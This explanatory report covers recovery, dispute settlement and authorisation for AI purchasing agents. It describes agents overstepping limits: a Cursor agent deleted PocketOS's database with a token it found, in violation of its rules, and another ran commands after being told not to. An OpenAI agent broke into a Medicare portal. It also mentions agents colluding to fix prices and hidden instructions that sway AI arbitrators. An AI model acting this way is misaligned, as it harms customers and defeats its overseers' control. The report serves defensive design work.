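| Before the mistake | 20 |
| First agent wrongly adds 40 | 60 |
| Second agent correctly adds 10 | 70 |

The right answer is now 30. Restoring the snapshot would give 20 and lose the second delivery, while the guarded command would leave 70. Subtracting 40 gives the right answer because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. This wouldn't work for an address or a price, where a new value replaces the old one.

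Other agents may also have used the wrong figure without changing it. If a maintenance agent saw 60 bearings due and cancelled an order for 15 from supplier B, correcting the stock database wouldn't restore that order. So the company needs to know which agents read a record as well as which changed it. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, so an operator would have to combine the logs to find an error that spread this way. Ding and colleagues report that almost all work on consistent rollback concerns single agents.

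Recovery software must also decide how much to undo. RAC rolls back everything. Zhai and colleagues suggest returning to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. If *k* is the point to which the agent returns, the rule tries to minimise

compensation cost after *k* + work discarded after *k*

Under the paper's assumptions, going back further than necessary can only increase both costs. In tests with simulated tools, the rule matched the quality of a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

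However, the rule undoes everything the agent did after the chosen point, even if it is unrelated. If the agent ordered unrelated filters after the bearings, the rule would cancel those too. If the company has good records of which actions depend on which, it can cancel the bearings and keep the filters. If those records are incomplete, a wider rollback is safer for the agent's own files, but a person should decide before software cancels orders with a supplier.

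### Repeated payments and revived permissions

Restarting an agent from a snapshot can cause new damage. Suppose software saves the payment sub-agent's state at 10:00. The sub-agent pays a €2,400 invoice at 10:05, and its computer crashes a minute later. The restored sub-agent has no record of the payment, so it pays the invoice again.

Ordinary software avoids carrying out the same request twice by using an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. Wang and colleagues point out that this can fail with agents, because the model may word the request differently when it writes it again. If the key depends on the wording, "Invoice 881, bearings" and "Bearings, inv. 881" look like different payments. The gateway should create the key from the supplier's identifier and the invoice number, which stay the same.

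Calls with an unknown result are another risk during recovery. RAC marks a call that returns an error as failed, and its published procedure rolls back completed actions. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a retry could pay twice and a rollback could miss the payment. Agent libOS, Zhang's system, records the intended action before sending a request. If the system crashes before the result arrives, it marks the result as unknown and doesn't resend the request. It can request a receipt from the provider if the provider supports this, and otherwise the task can wait for a person.

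Ding and colleagues describe another defence, from a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and replays the recorded results after a restart. When the restored sub-agent tried to pay the invoice, the gateway would return the receipt from 10:05 without contacting the bank.

Restoring a snapshot can also bring back withdrawn permissions or a single-use approval that the agent has already used. Zhang's system prevents the first problem by checking current grants. The company should go further and keep tokens, used approvals and the spending ledger out of the agent's snapshots. If someone restored the ledger to 10:00 along with the agent, the budget would show €2,400 that the company no longer has.

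### A recovery procedure

These problems suggest an order for the work:

1. Stop. Pause the agent, its sub-agents and any tool calls waiting to run. The agent shouldn't try to repair its own mistake.
2. Revoke. Withdraw the agent's grants and replace every credential it could have read, including those that nobody meant it to use.
3. Preserve the records. Copy the logs and the current state before changing anything, because the current state may contain later work.
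4. Find the dependents. Start from the first wrong action and trace everything that used its results, including in other companies' systems.
5. Choose a method for each effect. Restore a snapshot, reverse a single edit or take a compensating action. If nothing works, tell the people affected.
6. Verify. Check that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later work is still there. Only then should the agent restart, with new credentials.

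The person or program doing the recovery needs a separate account. Otherwise, revoking the agent's access in step two would also block the cancellations in step five.

### The PocketOS deletion

The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

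Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

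Railway's version comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the request but differ on other points:

| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What was the token for? | Adding and removing web domains; nothing warned PocketOS that it could also delete data | It had access to the whole account, the widest level available |
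| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, Railway's tokens all had full powers | Yes, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| Did the data come back? | Not at the time of writing, more than 30 hours later | Yes, all of it |

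The last difference is timing. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway both said the data was back.

Railway's and Crane's accounts of the token can both be largely right, since Railway is the better source on which token levels existed and Crane on what a customer noticed. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion. But the account, workspace and project levels that Abdelwahab describes mainly limit where a token works. A token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its database, so Crane's demand for limits on individual operations is reasonable.

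Stopping the agent after nine seconds would have been too late to save PocketOS's volume, but it could have prevented further changes. PocketOS also had to revoke the domain token and any other secret in the files the agent could read.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. That answer is weak evidence because the model wrote it afterward and may not have described what caused the deletion. The records to preserve were the deletion request, the agent's session log and Railway's server logs.

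Most of those who depended on the data were outside PocketOS. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

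PocketOS first restored the three-month-old backup, which got its customers working again but left a large gap in the data. Railway later recovered the missing data, but by then the rental companies could have added new bookings to the temporary database. Overwriting that database with the recovered one would have erased any new bookings, as in the file tests. The safe approach was to merge the two databases and check the result against the payment records. Neither account describes how PocketOS combined them.

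Instructions to the agent did not remove the need for a way to undo the deletion. According to Crane, both Cursor's general rules and the project's rules included instructions not to run destructive commands. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", then ran more commands.

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. It has since extended the delay to the programming interface and to backups, so a mistaken deletion can be reversed if someone notices it in time. PocketOS would have noticed at once because its service stopped working, but a company might not miss an old archive for weeks. The host should therefore alert a person when the 48 hours begin, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to shorten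 the delay. The company should also keep another backup under an account that the agent can't reach.

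## Settling conflicts and disputes

Cancelling the wrong bearings cost €60, and someone has to decide whether the company or supplier A pays. Disputes like this begin after an agent has acted, but two agents can also conflict while they are still working. These conflicts are usually easier to settle, because neither agent has bought, sent or deleted anything yet.

### Conflicts between working agents

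Suppose the warehouse has 20 bearings left. The stock sub-agent wants to reserve 15 for repair job 5512, and a maintenance agent that works for another manager wants 15 for a different machine. Both agents have valid grants, so the permission rules would allow either request. The company could choose between them in several ways:

| Method | How it settles the conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
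| Priority rule | Repairs to stopped machines come first | Someone has to foresee the conflict |
| Lock | The first agent to lock the stock record finishes before the other starts | The order of arrival decides, whatever the need |
| Declared intentions | Both agents announce their plans, and software reports the overlap | Software can't detect an overlap that the agents don't declare |
| Vote | Several agents judge which job matters more | Agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes |
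| Escalation | The plant manager decides | A person may take hours and can't handle many cases |

A priority rule works best for conflicts the company can foresee. The rule should rely on records the agents can't edit, such as the maintenance system's list of stopped machines, because an agent could otherwise describe its own job as urgent. The same kind of rule can settle conflicting instructions. If the purchasing manager wants the cheapest bearings and the maintenance manager wants the fastest delivery, the company might let the maintenance manager decide while a machine is stopped. The €10,000 limit applies in either case.

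Locks suit changes that take a few seconds. Longer locks can lead to deadlock, in which two agents wait for each other. For example, the stock sub-agent might lock the bearings and wait for the budget while the maintenance agent locks the budget and waits for the bearings. The company can prevent this by making every agent take its locks in the same order. Each lock also needs an expiry time, in case the agent holding it crashes.

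### Declared intentions in MPAC

Escalation works inside a company because someone has authority over both agents. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for agents whose principals have no authority over one another, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that edit a shared delivery schedule. A program called the coordinator manages the exchange:

1. Each agent announces what it intends to do, which resources it will change and how long the plan remains valid.
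2. The coordinator compares the resources and reports any overlap to both agents.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the report and can give its reasons.
4. If they can't agree, one of them can refer the conflict to an arbiter that the parties have chosen in advance.
5. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator freezes the resources in conflict and rejects new changes to them.

The protocol also detects changes based on outdated information. Each proposed change includes a hash of the record as the agent last read it. If the record has changed since then, the coordinator rejects the proposal and the agent has to redo its work on the current version.

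MPAC has a mode in which agents act first and report afterwards, and another in which they wait for the coordinator's approval. Orders and payments need approval first, because a conflict report can't recover money an agent has already sent.

The coordinator can miss a conflict if two agents describe their plans differently. If one agent declares "bearings" and another declares "gearbox parts", a simple comparison won't reveal that both want the same 20 bearings. The parties also have to trust whoever runs the coordinator. Qian and colleagues assume the coordinator is honest and leave a full analysis of dishonest participants to later work, so the protocol is better suited to partners than to companies that expect to cheat each other.

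MPAC was tested in several live demonstrations. In one, two agents using Claude chose overlapping changes to a program, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicate code. After the conflict report, both replied that the security fix should go first.

In a separate test, run only once, three agents reviewed changes to a program. The review took 131.8 seconds when they worked one after another and 27.4 seconds using MPAC, which let them work in parallel. Any system that let them work in parallel would have produced part of this gain.

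### Agreement among agents built on one model

The two Claude agents were probably right about the security fix, but their agreement adds little evidence for it because they were the same model with different role descriptions.

Suppose three agents vote and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that in 80% of cases all three give the same answer because they share a model. The majority's error rate becomes

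0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.8% ≈ 8.6%

The vote is then hardly better than a single agent. The 80% figure is invented, but the problem also arises when agents share a source. Three different models that all read the same outdated part number would probably agree on the wrong bearing. Checking the machine's manual would help more than asking a fourth agent.

Agents can also reach an agreement that their principals aren't allowed to make. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Competition law in many countries prohibits competing buyers from fixing prices. The purchasing agent therefore needs a rule against negotiating with rival buyers, even if every agent involved rates the deal as good.

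### Contesting a finished action

Once an agent has acted, the people it affected need a procedure that doesn't depend on the agent. For a dispute between the company and supplier A, the contract could specify these steps:

1. Notice. The party that objects identifies the action, the harm and what it wants, and writes to a named contact.
2. Hold. The amount in dispute stays in an account that neither side can draw on. The rest of the invoice gets paid as usual.
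3. Evidence. Each side has five working days to supply the order, the grant behind it, the messages and the delivery records. The company takes its part from the audit record.
4. Decision. A person or body named in the contract decides and gives reasons.
5. Remedy. The losing side pays, replaces the goods or corrects a record, or the company takes another compensating action.
6. Appeal. Either side has ten days to ask someone else to review the decision, and the remedy remains provisional until then.

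A hold on disputed payments needs a limit because a buyer could otherwise dispute every invoice to delay paying. The contract could require a party to pay interest on money it held back without good reason.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, list six questions that a decision about an agent's action has to answer. They apply to the €60 cancellation fee as follows:

| Question | Answer for the wrong bearings |
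|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to act? | Yes, the order was within its grant |
| What did it do? | It ordered 40 bearings from supplier A |
| Did this fulfil the task? | No, they were the wrong size |
| What caused the failure? | An outdated part number in the company's stock database |
| What was the loss? | €60 |
| What should happen now? | The company pays |

If supplier A had provided the outdated part number, the answers about authority and loss would be the same, but supplier A would have to pay. A system that checks only whether the agent had permission therefore can't determine who should pay.

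### The Medicare portal breach

Nobody can contest an action without knowing about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
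| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

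The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The agency learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. If complaints had been due within 60 days of the breach, the deadline would have passed before the agency knew about it. The deadline for contesting an agent's action should therefore start when the affected party receives notice.

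Better detection would have solved only part of the problem, because at least 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had documented the breach. The prime minister said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

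The delays inside the Australian government were shorter but also avoidable. An operator should send notice to a named person and keep trying until someone acknowledges it. The notice should state that an agent was responsible, what it accessed or changed, and who can answer questions. Such notice matters most for people outside the company, who can't see its logs and have no contract requiring it to tell them anything.

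### What a signed mandate proves

The outcome of many purchase disputes depends on what the buyer authorised. A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for mandates, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing its standardisation.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent is allowed to buy particular items on particular terms. A Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent is allowed to pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which lists the items and the price, so nobody can attach a mandate to a different purchase without being detected.

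The evidence differs according to whether the user is present:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | The exact purchase | Limits, such as the permitted items and a maximum price |
| The final mandates carry the signature of | The user | The agent, using a key named in the user's signed limits |
| The recipients check | The signature and the match with the checkout | Also whether the purchase is within the limits |
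| This proves | The user approved this purchase | The user approved the limits, and the agent chose a purchase within them |

In AP2, users give their approval on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software, without a language model. AP2 also accepts a signature from a trusted agent provider in place of the user's. In that case, the evidence that a person approved anything is only as reliable as the provider.

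The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, an examiner repeats the original checks, recalculates the hash of the checkout and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. The merchant may hold half of this evidence and the payment companies the other half, so the buyer should keep copies of both.

AP2 leaves three things to others that matter to the purchasing agent:

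- It doesn't specify how to resolve a dispute or how long to keep the evidence.
- It doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the purchasing agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the company has to record that step itself.
- It forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate (one that contains only limits) unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. The company's payment provider should enforce it too.

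### A request for grade A and a signed order for grade B

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent for 40 grade A bearings for up to €2,400. The agent drafts a mandate that allows bearings from supplier A up to that price but leaves out the grade. The manager approves it on a phone without noticing the omission. The agent then signs a cheaper offer for grade B bearings, and supplier A delivers what was ordered. The bearings wear out too quickly for the machine.

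Every signature is valid, and every check AP2 requires would pass. The mandate proves that the manager approved limits that didn't specify a grade, and the final order proves that the agent chose grade B. Neither contains the manager's original request. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that mandate protocols don't show that the signed purchase matched what the person asked for.

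If the mandate had specified grade A, supplier A's software should have refused the order, because AP2 requires the merchant to check every limit. The best safeguard is therefore a form that won't accept a mandate for bearings with an empty grade field. The company should also store the original request with the mandate, because the manager would need the request to show that the agent had left something out.

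Valid documents can also refer to different versions of a deal. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, describe a compliance check on a supplier's first offer. The supplier then revises the terms, and the buyer's agent accepts the new version. The logs contain a genuine check and a genuine acceptance, but they don't show that the check covered the accepted terms. Citing the exact version of the offer in both documents solves this problem. Eberhardt and Habiba add that a valid signature identifies the account that signed but doesn't show that its holder had authority to commit the organisation. They ran their design in a test environment, so they can't say how well it would work in real trade.

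A mandate can also become unsuitable after the user signs it, for example if the price or return policy changes. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) proposes checking such facts again just before the action. In seven invented scenarios, the software first allowed an action and then blocked it when a relevant fact changed. This check would not have helped with the grade B order, because none of the facts changed.

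### Who bears the loss

The loss could fall on different parties depending on where the grade went missing:

| What the records show | Who probably bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| The order was for grade A, but supplier A delivered grade B | Supplier A |
| The mandate required grade A, but supplier A accepted an order for grade B | Supplier A, if the contract required it to check the mandate |
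| The mandate had no grade, and the order was for grade B | The company |
| Supplier A wrongly stated that grade B suited the machine | Supplier A |
| The agent software ignored a grade setting | The company, which may have a claim against the software's provider |

The company in this example would probably have to pay, because its mandate didn't specify a grade. Its contract with supplier A could change that, for instance by requiring supplier A to deliver only grade A unless a person confirms otherwise, or by letting the company return unused parts within 14 days for a fixed fee. Such terms are the most reliable protection because the law on AI agents is still unsettled.

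Under agency law, which covers people who act for others, an employee who exceeds secret instructions can still bind an employer whose own conduct led the other side to believe that the employee had authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the doctrine doesn't fit exactly, but supplier A could make a similar argument because the company gave the agent a mandate and supplier A had no way to know about the manager's request for grade A. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

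Laws on electronic transactions also tend to favour the supplier. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but this doesn't help a company whose own agent made the mistake.

The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. Under an optional rule, the other side can't rely on an action that it should have known the user didn't expect. This rule might help the company if it had bought only grade A for five years, but a model law has no force until a country adopts it.

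### Card chargebacks

If the company paid by card, it could ask its bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant through the card network. The usual grounds include fraud, non-delivery and goods that don't match their description. None of these clearly fits, because the company gave the agent the means to pay and the grade B bearings arrived as described.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. In the United States, federal protections mainly cover consumers, so a business relies more on its contract with the card issuer and on the network's rules. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that card networks' rules now address purchases by agents. Those rules make the evidence more important, but an authorised purchase of the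 wrong grade still isn't fraud.

On 25 November 2026, Shopify announced that it was giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Buyers who don't keep their own records may therefore find it harder to win disputes. JPMorgan Chase now blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have shared with them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). This is reasonable because the bank can't tell from a shared card number what the customer allowed.

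A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS argues that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would give providers a strong reason to prevent such errors, but it isn't a general rule today. It also wouldn't by itself settle the grade B case, where the agent went against the manager's request but stayed within the signed mandate. Someone would first have to decide whether the request or the mandate counts as the instructions.

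### RAILS and its minimum standard of evidence

RAILS is a proposed system for deciding whether an agent met its obligation before money changes hands for good. The parties first sign an obligation that sets out the task, the criteria for success and a floor, which is the weakest class of evidence they will accept. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan define six classes:

| Class | Source of the evidence | Example |
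|---|---|---|
| SELF | The acting agent, unsigned | The agent's note that it ordered the right grade |
| SIGN | The acting agent, signed | The agent's signed order |
| WIT | A third party that witnessed the event | An independent inspector's report on the bearings |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | A carrier's delivery receipt |
| ATT | A hardened computing environment | A test log from protected hardware |
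| PROOF | A cryptographic proof that the result is correct | A proof that a calculation is right |

Each class is stronger than the ones above it, except that WIT and REC are not ranked against each other, because a witness and a receipt prove different things.

Several verifiers, which can be people or software, then judge the evidence. Each one declares which items it used, and its vote takes the class of the weakest item. A vote below the floor does not count. The result becomes final once the evidence meets the floor, confidence is high enough, no conflict between verifiers remains, and the time for appeals has passed. Until then, every payment must be reversible.

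The floor would stop an agent from getting paid on its own word, but the ranking could disqualify a vote because the verifier used more good evidence. Suppose the parties set the floor at WIT. An inspector's report on the bearings would count. But if a verifier used both the report and the carrier's receipt, its vote would drop to SIGN, the strongest class below both WIT and REC, and would not count. RAILS lets its users add classes, so they could avoid this by adding one for any independent source, placing it between SIGN and the other two, and using it as the floor.

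The classes also rank evidence by source, regardless of its relevance. A carrier's receipt can prove that a box arrived, but not that it contained grade A bearings.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that RAILS never issues a material settlement on evidence below its minimum standard. They acknowledge that this result follows immediately from the definitions. The proof also assumes that verifiers honestly report what they used. RAILS is a specification, and the proof doesn't show that the system's decisions would be correct or that companies would accept them.

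### Escrow and compensation

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on where the money is held while the parties wait and who pays after a failure. Its Agentic Risk Standard distinguishes two kinds of job.

Some jobs, such as writing a report, put only the service fee at risk. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it only after the work passes an agreed check.

Other jobs, such as buying parts or trading currency, require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and compensates the user if a specified failure occurs. The underwriter can require the agent's provider to post collateral, which it keeps if the agent fails.

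Suppose an outside purchasing service buys the bearings for a fee of €50. If 2% of such purchases fail and each failure costs the full €2,400, the expected loss is

0.02 × €2,400 = €48

The premium would have to exceed €48 to cover the underwriter's costs, so insurance would roughly double the price of the service. If the provider posted €1,000 in collateral, the underwriter's expected loss would fall to 0.02 × €1,400 = €28, but the provider could not use that money elsewhere.

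These figures are invented. Underwriters have little basis for estimating real failure rates, which can change when a provider updates its model. If many customers use the same model, one flaw could cause hundreds of claims at once, so underwriters would need larger reserves than the average loss alone would require.

Escrow requires someone to decide whether the work was acceptable, and RAILS describes how to make that decision, so the two schemes can work together. For the grade B bearings, both would depend on the written agreement. If it specified only "bearings", a RAILS verifier could find that the agent had met its obligation, and the escrow would pay supplier A. Insurance could cover a mismatch with the manager's request only if the policy defined that failure and the company could prove what the manager had asked for.

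Hua and colleagues tested their standard only in a simulation of users, providers and underwriters. The simulation can show how the rules interact under chosen assumptions, but not whether real underwriters would offer cover at a price people would pay.

### The evidence that merchants' websites supply

A decision about a purchase often depends on the terms the agent saw. In October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues published a pilot benchmark that tests whether websites let agents in, state terms clearly enough for a decision and leave evidence of those terms.

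For example, an agent might have to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page shows the nightly rate and says it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If it books anyway and the final price is too high, the agent's own record is the only evidence of what the page showed.

The pilot had three parts:

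| Sample | Main result |
|---|---|
| Full assessment of four large merchants | None published enough to confirm that an offer met the buyer's instructions |
| Access test on 555 sites | Two kinds of openly automated visitor could not read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%) |
| Automatic scoring of 330 online stores | 115 (35%) supplied enough evidence for a ranking, and the full price was clear at 18 |

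Access was worst at travel sites, where the automated visitors failed at 43% of 35 sites, compared with 29% of retail sites. The tests never disguised the software as a person or bypassed a block, so an agent working in a user's own browser might get further.

The stores with enough evidence to rank had a median score of about 90, so software can read many sites once it gets access. The missing full price is a more serious problem, because almost every mandate has a spending limit.

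The pilot doesn't show that poor websites cause more disputes. It also used the RAILS classes, which two of its authors had designed, to grade evidence, and it studied consumer sites, not industrial suppliers. A buyer can still act on the result with little effort. The purchasing agent's gateway should save each quote with a timestamp and request the supplier's signature. If the supplier won't sign, a person should confirm the terms of expensive orders.

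### People, AI systems and smart contracts as arbitrators

Arbitration is a private process in which both sides agree to accept someone else's decision. A person has traditionally made that decision, but parties can also use an AI system or a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when coded conditions are met:

| | Person | AI system | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | Minutes | Usually seconds or minutes once it has the data |
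| Bias | May favour a company that provides regular work | May favour the first, the longer or the more familiar argument | Reflects whoever wrote the conditions and supplies the data |
| Appeal | Often narrow, unless the parties agree otherwise | A person can review the decision | Only if the code provides for it |
| Enforceability | Courts in most countries enforce awards | Uncertain as an award, but a contract can make it binding | Automatic for the money it holds |

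People are the best choice to settle large or unusual disputes. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries generally enforce foreign arbitration awards and can refuse only on limited grounds. But human arbitration costs too much for a dispute over a €60 fee.

An AI system could settle small cases cheaply, but the parties could exploit its biases. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers like the model's own, as well as vulnerability to manipulative wording. A supplier could therefore gain an advantage by writing more, or by hiding instructions to the arbitrator in an invoice. A company can test for position bias by presenting the two sides again in the opposite order, and can send the case to a person if the decision changes.

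Results can also depend on which model judges the dispute. Sfiris cites an online shopping simulation in which leading AI evaluators disagreed about identical conversations. The parties should therefore name the model and version in advance, and choose one that neither side's agent uses. In one of MPAC's demonstrations, a Claude agent settled a dispute between other Claude agents. This showed that the escalation messages worked, but not that the decision was fair.

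The legal status of an AI's decision in a dispute is uncertain. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. Two companies can still agree by contract to follow an AI's decision. If one then refuses, the other would probably have to sue for breach of contract rather than ask a court to enforce the decision as an arbitration award.

A smart contract relies on a person or device to report the bearings' grade, and it will pay out whether the report is true or false. Some blockchain schemes let challengers put up money to dispute a result, but the people who judge the challenge still need reliable evidence. A smart contract can hold the disputed money and carry out a decision, but it is a poor way to decide what "suitable bearings" meant.

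For the purchasing agent, an AI system could reasonably decide disputes below €500, and either side could ask for human review. Larger disputes would go directly to a person. The limit should apply to the total amount disputed with each supplier in a month, or someone could split a large claim into small ones.

### Cancellation windows at machine speed

A cancellation window gives the buyer a fixed time to withdraw without proving that anyone was at fault. Reid and colleagues include these windows among the ways to reverse a deal between companies that share rules. The windows work well if people run both businesses, because little usually happens in the few hours before someone reads the confirmation.

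Agents can do much more in that time. Suppose supplier A gives buyers 24 hours to cancel. Its agent orders steel one minute after receiving the order for bearings, the steel company's agent books a truck a minute later, and the trucking company's agent turns down another customer. At one step a minute, 1,440 steps could follow before the window closes. The purchasing manager could still cancel the bearings the next morning, but that wouldn't undo the truck booking or bring back the customer the trucking company turned down.

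A shorter window would reduce the number of steps but might close before any person saw the order. A better rule would require the supplier's agent to wait until the window closes before it commits anyone else. That would delay every order by a day, so the companies could apply the rule only to orders above €1,000.

They could also allow cancellation until supplier A's agent makes its first outside commitment, and automatically check the price, grade and part number before then. These checks could find the missing grade in seconds, but a person would still have to notice any mistake the checks don't cover. RAILS keeps payments reversible until the appeal period ends, but a refund doesn't undo what other companies have done in the meantime.

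## Testing the whole layer and finding its weak points

The company now has grants, a gateway, an audit log, a recovery procedure and agreed terms for disputes. Before the purchasing agent spends real money, someone has to check that these parts work together. Revoking a grant quickly achieves little, for example, if a sub-agent can still order through a supplier's website.

### An acceptance test with seven requirements

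Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorisation, each addressing a way that existing systems fail. The tests and pass conditions below are invented. The company would run most of the tests on a copy of its system, with test accounts at the supplier and the bank.

| Requirement | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Pick 100 past orders and payments from invoices and bank statements | The log names the person and every grant behind all 100, without anyone piecing records together by hand |
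| Explicit delegation | Give a colleague the written grants, the policy and 20 proposed tool calls | The colleague correctly predicts all 20 decisions |
| Attenuation | Have each sub-agent request an extra supplier, a higher amount and a later date than its delegator has | No sub-agent receives more than its delegator holds |
| Aggregation bounds | Have three sub-agents each order €4,000 of parts at the same moment, and repeat this 1,000 times | The total never exceeds €10,000 in any run |
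| Temporal validity | Revoke the grant while one order is waiting and another is on its way to the supplier | The first order stops, the software sends the second for cancellation, and a saved copy of the old token no longer works |
| Runtime enforcement | Try to order through the gateway, a supplier's website and a direct network connection, with a hostile instruction in an invoice | No order takes effect without a decision from software outside the model |
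| Tamper-resistant audit | Change an old log entry from an administrator's account | The auditor detects the change by comparing the log with an outside witness's copy of the root |

The revocation test adapts a scenario from the review. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent still has its credentials. Queries made before the withdrawal must succeed, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would pass.

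The aggregation test covers only money, so combined information needs its own test. The company could run the same request for quotes twice, changing only the production calendar from relaxed to urgent, and check that the messages to suppliers are the same. The fixed quote template should pass this test, but free negotiation with a supplier's agent probably wouldn't.

### What existing mechanisms cover

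Surapani and colleagues screened about 180 works and kept 89, mostly from 2023 to 2026 and many of them preprints. They call the result a structured narrative review and warn that a different set of sources could change the ratings.

Two authors separately rated how well ten families of mechanisms, such as OAuth, capabilities and sandboxes, meet each requirement. They disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings and settled these by discussion. They found no coverage in 43 cases. The best rating for each requirement is more useful than this count, because no single mechanism is expected to meet every requirement. A sandbox, for example, isn't expected to keep an audit log.

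They also rated three reference set-ups. The first uses MCP servers with OAuth inside a single organisation. The second uses Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service in which each agent runs under a role in Amazon's access system. In the third, an agent delegates work to another organisation's agent, and the two organisations share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs.

| Requirement | Best mechanism | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
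|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Substantial | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | Complete | None | None | None |
| Aggregation bounds | Partial | None | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | Complete | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Substantial | Partial | Substantial | None |

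A "complete" rating applies only within a mechanism's own scope. Capabilities are rated complete because they guarantee attenuation, but neither of the first two set-ups passes narrowed capabilities between agents. Sandboxes also have this rating because they control every effect on the host computer, but they can't be used to tell whether the user wanted an email sent.

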